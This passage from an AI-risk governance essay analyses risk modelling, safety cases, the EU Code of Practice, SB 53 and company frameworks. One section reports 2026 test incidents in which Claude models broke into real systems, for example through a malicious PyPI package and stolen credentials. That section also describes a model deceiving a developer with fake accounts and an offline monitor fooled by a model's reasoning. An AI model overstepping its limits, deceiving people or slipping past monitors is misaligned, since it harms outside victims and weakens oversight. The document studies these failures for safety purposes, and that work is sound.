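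Validation is harder still, because proving a model of a catastrophe accurate requires observing the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. The participants suggested several partial checks. Modellers can vary an uncertain input to see whether the result changes much. They can also check whether the most important factors keep the same ranking when different experts supply the numbers, for example by using Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs that produced it. Both checks are worth doing, but a model can pass them and still be wrong, since they test only its stability.

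Comparing one part of a model with a randomised trial is more convincing. If the model assumes that AI raises novices' success rate from 15 to 25 per cent and a trial finds 40 per cent, the modellers know which number to correct. Jackson and colleagues have them make the comparison before adding the trial's data to the model, because agreement with data they have already used would prove very little.

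The most practical proposal is to track assumptions. Modellers would list what each number depends on, with the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, so they could see which numbers were out of date when circumstances changed. In the hospital's model, one entry would be that the supplier updates the software monthly and the auditor checks each update after a week. If the supplier switched to weekly updates, each new version would arrive just as the auditor finished checking the last one. The participants did not agree on how often to revise a model, but they generally thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI model or a new type of attack, should prompt a revision.

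The research priorities include standards for reporting test results, tests designed for particular scenarios, ways of judging coverage, and experiments that validate parts of a model. Jackson and colleagues emphasise institutions even more. They want independent evaluators and warn against letting one organisation both advise a developer and audit it. They also want developers to disclose more detail to trusted bodies than to the public, and they want the law to protect people who report a danger in good faith before a remedy exists. One precedent is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators.

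### Anthropic's cybersecurity-test incidents

Several of these problems came up in the summer of 2026, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in a longer assessment on 9 September. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts in its public products.

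In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task.

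Anthropic first explained the incidents mainly as operational failures. The models appeared to think that the internet they had reached was part of the simulation, and Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote this in its reasoning. If this explanation is right, the model should stop when it has better evidence that the systems are real. Anthropic tested this by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record with the evidence changed. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it did not meaningfully change what the model did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case the model stopped.

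Anthropic therefore revised its explanation. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task. It also acknowledges that it relied too much on the models' own accounts of their beliefs.

Reruns also showed that the most reassuring event was weaker evidence against the pathway than it seemed. The internal research model had stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it backed off only about 5.5 per cent of the time.

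Compared with the five steps of the rogue-deployment pathway, the incidents give uneven support:

| Step | Evidence from the four incidents |
|---|---|
| Overreach | Strong support, although the instructions did not say which systems were off limits |
| Access | Strong support, at least for models without the usual safeguards |
| Independence | None: Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task |
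| Evasion | Mixed: Anthropic found no concealment, but it did not discover the incidents until later |
| Persistence | None: Anthropic describes no case in which people tried to stop a model and failed |

Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials, which resembles how AIs acquire resources in many takeover scenarios. But the money was for a phone number, so that it could register an email address for the exercise. This is evidence that an agent may seek money when a task calls for it, but not that it would try to keep running afterwards.

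The evidence on evasion is more worrying than the lack of concealment suggests. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January and came to light only in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also tested whether its existing safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters that block hacking requests in its public products would have stopped all three. Results were less consistent for "auto mode", which checks a coding agent's actions before they take effect, and for the offline monitor, which reviews records afterwards.

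| Model | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Would have caught it |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have caught it, but probably only because the model described the harm |

The offline monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A model can therefore get past a monitor without trying to, and a threat model that assumes this requires deliberate concealment would miss the danger.

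Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Whenever the newer models did harm, they correctly stated that the situation was fake. Recognising a simulation may therefore make a model behave worse, because there are no real victims, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Testers cannot assume that this recognition always makes a model look safer than it is.

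A separate incident that AISI reported in August partly fills a gap in this evidence. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so no configuration error was to blame. XenoSpectrum reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. This case shows a model deceiving a person outside the test, and Anthropic's finding that the models concealed nothing does not cover it.

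How much these incidents should change someone's estimate depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who gave each of the five steps a 50 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, would put the chance of the whole pathway at about 3 per cent. If overreach and access became certain, that would rise to 12.5 per cent, but the result would still depend on three steps for which the incidents provide little or no direct support. Most of the analysis is also Anthropic's own, though the company has given METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

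### PHP2Shell: the feared attack and the record

A threat model can also fail to come true, and the reason then matters. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on, released emergency patches for two critical flaws known together as PHP2Shell. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, says AI discovered them. News of the flaws had leaked before the patches were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, and Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes mass patching worldwide.

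Attackers moved as quickly as feared. The security firm OffSeq runs decoy servers to attract attacks, and its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the earliest apparent attempt to about 16 hours before the patch. But over 48 hours the firm saw attempts from only nine internet addresses, and its decoys could not show whether an attack would have worked. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers by 26 October, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

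Later coverage did not settle how serious PHP2Shell was. The headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, says the attack "ravages servers", which is hard to reconcile with the other reports. On 3 December, Irei was still asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

The wave of break-ins may not have come because attackers were less able or less interested than people feared, or because the patches and closures stopped them in time. Sites that stayed unpatched would help to show which explanation is right. Suppose 5 per cent of sites still had the flaws a month later. If those sites were broken into no more often than patched ones, the fear was probably exaggerated. If they were broken into twenty times as often, patching probably prevented a disaster. A forecast that specified this comparison in October could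 have been checked whether or not site owners acted on the warning.

The comparison would also need a time limit. Intruders may stay hidden for months, and *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 23 November that a new flaw had reopened the same route. How much AI contributed is also uncertain. Ferreira reports that a small team of maintainers had known about one bug two years earlier, so people could find it without the AI systems of 2026. AI may have contributed by making the problem urgent or by helping attackers exploit it, but the number of attacks alone is not enough to tell which.

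### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Two assessors may agree that a risk is low but have incompatible reasons. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

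An invented example shows why the reasons matter. A company and a reviewer both put the risk from a model at 0.1 per cent, but they get there differently:

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerously misaligned | 5% | 50% |
| It is capable of causing a catastrophe, if so | 50% | 0.4% |
| The safeguards fail, if so | 4% | 50% |
| Overall risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Overall risk from a later model with a 50% chance of being capable enough | 0.1% | 12.5% |

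Someone who checked only the conclusion would find complete agreement. But if the reviewer is right, the next model could be 125 times as dangerous, and no one could predict that from the company's reassuring record. If a conclusion depends on a model's capabilities being limited, those capabilities need to be tested regularly, and the conclusion becomes harder to defend as models approach the maximum score on the tests.

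Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions when the company checked the review before publication.

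A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, had a similar result. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but they found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was "very low".

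Outside readers can check less of this than the reviewers could. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. The public therefore has a valuable second opinion from people who saw the evidence, but must take many of their reasons on trust.

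### Safety cases and what they inherit

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this triage model is safe for this hospital", and divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported by a test, a record or an analysis. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* has much the same form. Its eight numbered claims include that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that "Threat modeling is sufficient" (the seventh claim).

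That seventh claim has to meet the standard that the Reactor Safety Study's reviewers proposed, which is that whatever the analysts left out must add little to the total risk. The hospital's event tree did not meet it, because it left out staff shortages and so put the probability of harm at little more than half its true value. Excellent data for every number in the tree would have made a safety case more persuasive without correcting this error.

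Anthropic's tests had a gap like this before the incidents. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A safety case based on those tests would have had the same gap, even if the models had passed them all. Anthropic has since added such exercises and expects that other gaps remain.

Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases cannot replace risk modelling, because someone writing a safety case wants to support a claim about safety and does not set out to find every scenario or estimate its likelihood. They would use risk models as inputs to safety cases. Jackson and colleagues agree. In their account, the risk model supplies pathways, probabilities and severities, and the safety case organises them into an argument about whether to deploy the system. This makes the argument easier to criticise, but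 the safety case still depends on somebody having thought of the right pathways.

If every route to a catastrophe requires an ability that the system lacks, its developer does not need to list all the routes. An argument from safeguards depends more on a complete list, because a safeguard that blocks the known routes may not block an unknown one. This supports the reason METR found most convincing, but an argument from inability no longer holds once the system gains the ability and, like a capability threshold, it does not cover harm from incompetence. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibilities that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that capabilities change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than it thinks. Any of these would weaken the evidence that the ability is missing.

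## What laws and company frameworks require developers to list and model

No one is required to act on an entry in the MIT repository, but a developer that ignores a risk on an official list may have to pay a fine or withdraw its model. Official lists also tend to be much shorter. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks, while the repository has 24 subdomains.

### How the EU Code turns a list into duties

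The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines its four risks more narrowly than their names suggest. For example, cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A developer that signs the safety chapter must assess all four risks for each of its most advanced models.

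It also has to look for other risks. Under Measure 2.1, it does this in three stages:

1. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and harm to non-humans.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. The Code lists many possible sources, including a model's ability to evade oversight and its tendency to collude with other AI systems.
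3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

The last stage can eliminate most of a catalogue because the AI Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The chatbot's wrong dose for a feverish child would probably not meet that definition, since a much weaker chatbot could make the same mistake. The stock market crash caused by several banks' trading agents might not meet it either, and it would be hard for any one developer to identify because each assesses only its own model.

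For every risk that remains, the developer has further duties:

| Measure | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" |
| 3.3 | Model the risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" |
| 3.4 | Estimate probability and severity, in numbers or in words such as "moderate" |
| 4.1 | Decide whether the risk is acceptable |
| 4.2 | Go ahead with the model only if it is |
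| 7.3 | Report the results to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models |

This requires much more than a checklist, because the developer must describe how each risk could come about. But the pathway may have little influence on the final decision. Under Measure 4.1, developers sort models into tiers defined by capability for the four named risks, and they can choose whether to include risk estimates in those tiers. They must take their modelling into account when they decide, but the Code does not specify how.

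The Code may also favor developers that think of fewer scenarios. A developer can skip outside testing for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The conditions include that the developer foresees no materially different scenario for the new model, and that the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. A developer that thinks of fewer scenarios will find the first of these conditions easier to meet.

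### The undefined "state of the art"

The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. Neither definition would help a company choose between a fault tree, a Bayesian network and a written description. Jackson and colleagues report that specialists have not agreed on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is.

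Leaving the term open makes sense because if the Code had prescribed fault trees in 2025, developers might have to keep using them for harms with feedback loops, which fault trees handle badly. Under the Code, developers also record why they chose any method they rely on, and the AI Office can ask to see that record.

The disadvantage is that the results are hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks. Suppose two companies both report a "moderate" risk, but one gave its model a written test and the other ran a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with the model's help. The AI Office could not tell from the ratings which model was more dangerous. GovAI also finds that evaluations less consistently cover trusted access programmes,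 which can change how much biological risk a model poses.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives more detailed advice on another part of the Code. It includes a checklist and explains how companies should divide four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. This advice should help with problems like the one Carlucci and colleagues found, where nobody had the job of restricting a model's use. A similar checklist for risk modelling could set minimum requirements, such as naming every step and the evidence for it, without prescribing a technique.

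### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must still comply with the AI Act in some other way. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the Code's warning that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

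On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act. So enforcement has started, but the requests do not establish how good a risk model has to be.

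The office may not have enough people to judge that. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of staff in its evaluation unit. The experts who chaired the drafting called for a safety unit of 100 people in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that the Act's threshold for computing power could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

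### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is more precise about the size of the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are far below the ones in Saeri and colleagues' survey of experts. The model must also do one of three things:

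- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That version covered CBRN weapons and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention, but it had no separate entry for evading control. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law. The act applies from January 2027.

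China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance rather than law, and it covers a much wider range of risks. Chin describes two classes, inherent risks that come from models, data and systems, and application risks that affect cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking and ethics. A second version, from September 2025, added wider effects on society and the environment and gave more attention to loss of control. The framework matches risks with countermeasures but sets no numerical threshold and does not require developers to model pathways to harm.

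Three invented cases show what the lists leave out:

| Case | EU Code | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals direct an AI system step by step in cyberattacks that destroy $2 billion of property | Included | Probably left out, because people oversee the AI | Included |
| An AI system sends personalised lies to ten million voters | Included | Left out | Included |
| Sixty children die in separate wrong-dose cases | Probably left out | Left out, because there is no single incident | Included in general terms |

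The first case is the most surprising omission, since Murray and colleagues' models of cyberattacks mostly involve human criminals with AI help. The last case shows how a limit on single incidents excludes harm that builds up through many small incidents. China's framework includes all three cases, but a developer could do very little about any of them without breaking its rules.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It does not require them to set out a causal pathway, and Jackson and colleagues note that it mostly leaves the assessment methods undefined. Developers can use one document for both California and the EU. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), written for an imaginary company, draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. METR does not consider this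 example state of the art.

### How companies choose the risks they track

AI companies had their own lists of risks before these laws existed. Chin reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats three kinds of threat as matters of consensus: CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The companies' own frameworks differ in how they choose risks and how much they explain.

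OpenAI has the most explicit criteria. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five conditions. The wrong dose and the gradual disempowerment of humanity both seem to fail, for different reasons:

| Condition | Wrong dose | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: somebody can identify a causal pathway to severe harm | Yes, but not to harm this severe | Disputed |
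| Measurable: tests can closely track the capability | Yes | No agreed test |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Probably not | Yes |
| Net new: not already possible without advanced AI | No | Yes |
| Immediate or impossible to remedy | Yes, if a child dies | Yes, if permanent |

Leaving the wrong dose out of a framework for catastrophes makes sense, but leaving out gradual disempowerment is harder to defend. The main obstacle to including it is the lack of a test, which does not make the danger smaller. To address this problem, OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories", which it studies further although they do not yet meet its conditions for tracking. In April 2025 these included long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, while the tracked categories were biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

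That version of OpenAI's framework also stopped tracking persuasion, three months before the EU Code named harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI signed the Code, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU whether or not its own framework tracks it. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that the company has since explained how its safety work fits the Code. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

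In its framework, DeepMind considers the main pathways by which a model could cause severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities each would require, which it calls "critical capability levels". It publishes the levels with short explanations, but not the full pathways. OpenAI likewise publishes thresholds with a brief account of the harm each could lead to.

Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has provided for regular risk reports that explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together. The August report, which METR reviewed, is one of these, but it presents an argument about risk rather than a full set of pathways with a probability for each step.

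When a company publishes only a threshold, outsiders have a hard time criticising it. They can see that a model scored 60 per cent on a test with a limit of 70, but without the pathway they cannot tell whether the danger starts at 70. Companies have a good reason to withhold details of biological and cyber threats, since those details could help attackers. That reason is weaker for a pathway in which an AI system sabotages its developer's research, because the would-be attacker is the developer's own system. Even so, companies may not want such a system to learn exactly how they plan to catch it.

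Campos and colleagues criticised the companies' earlier frameworks for having no systematic way to identify risks and no clearly defined limit on how much risk to accept. OpenAI's conditions partly address the first criticism, but a capability threshold does not address the second because it is not a limit on risk.

### What more than 1,000 governance documents cover

A few prominent laws and frameworks may give a misleading picture of AI governance. In April 2026, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported the results of a broader survey. Researchers from the MIT AI Risk Initiative worked with CSET to classify over 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents. A language model rated how well each document covered the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository.

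The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the subdomains that the most and fewest documents covered:

| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

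Governance failure probably does not belong in the first column. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model handled this category too poorly for the result to be usable. The model tended to mark the category as covered whenever a document used governance language, as most governance documents do. CSET reports that, in an earlier pilot, the researchers chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

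AI welfare and multi-agent risks, two of the subdomains that laws cover least, are also the two that the fewest documents in the MIT repository mention, so laws and catalogues seem to share these gaps. Laws also rarely cover power centralisation, though the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated it among the most severe risks. This may be because lawmakers find it easier to require a security test than to decide how much power is too much.

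These counts are a poor measure of how well the law protects people. Many of the documents are only proposals, so fifty failed privacy bills would add more to the counts than one strict law on biological weapons. Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal, so the collection also provides little information about governance in China or the EU.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern* tries to measure strength as well as coverage. It scores 21 laws, standards and company frameworks on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score is 0.64, and company frameworks have the strongest coverage of risks from the most advanced models. The low average is not necessarily a failing, since a law on biological weapons should score 0 on unemployment. It is more worrying that hardly any of the 21 documents address economic and societal risks.

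### Short lists and open lists

One argument for short lists is that regulators can enforce them. If a developer has no risk model for cyber offence, the AI Office can point to the missing document. If the developer overlooks a risk that no list names, the office has to show that a careful company would have thought of it, which is much harder.

Every extra risk also takes time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If 200 AI models each needed four risk models, the 36 people in the evaluation unit would have 800 to review, or about 22 per person. If each needed ten, they would have about 56 per person and would probably read them less carefully.

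The argument for open lists is that a short list may omit the next serious harm. Campos and colleagues want developers to start from published catalogues, such as the MIT repository, and exclude a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Developers would record their reasons for each exclusion and have testers search for dangers outside the known categories. Scientists disagree about many of the repository's entries, so a developer that followed this standard strictly could exclude very few.

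Whether a strictly enforced short list prevents more harm than a loosely enforced open one depends on how much of the total harm the short list covers. Suppose that strict enforcement would prevent half of the harm from the risks on the short list, while looser enforcement of an open list would prevent 30 per cent of all harm. The short list is then better only if it covers more than 60 per cent of the total. It would prevent 40 per cent of all harm if it covered 80 per cent, but only 25 per cent if it covered half. Nobody knows the real share, for the same reasons that nobody can show that a catalogue is complete.

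The incidents of 2026 are modest evidence in favour of the short list. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Such an event falls under cyber offence, loss of control or both, so the EU did not need a longer list to anticipate it. The failure was in the flow of information. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the 'substantive enforcement' stage"), reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. But sudden break-ins are easy to notice, whereas a slow concentration of power could be missing from the list for years without producing an incident that exposed the gap.

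The EU Code combines the two approaches by naming four fixed risks and requiring developers to search for more. Its weak point is that the developer both runs the search and decides which results count. Outsiders can influence the search, because Measure 2.1 requires developers to consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel of independent experts. If the panel published a warning about trading agents, every signatory would have to consider it, without any change to the Code.

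The fixed part of the list can change too, though more slowly. The Code's chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. The AI Act already has a quicker procedure for its separate list of high-risk uses of AI. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* notes that the EU can amend that list through delegated acts, without passing a new law.

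An easier improvement would be for developers to publish the risks they considered and rejected, with a sentence explaining each rejection. The Code already requires them to describe to the AI Office how they searched for risks, but the public receives at most a summary. A list of rejected risks would rarely help an attacker, and it would let an economist or a doctor object before the model's release.
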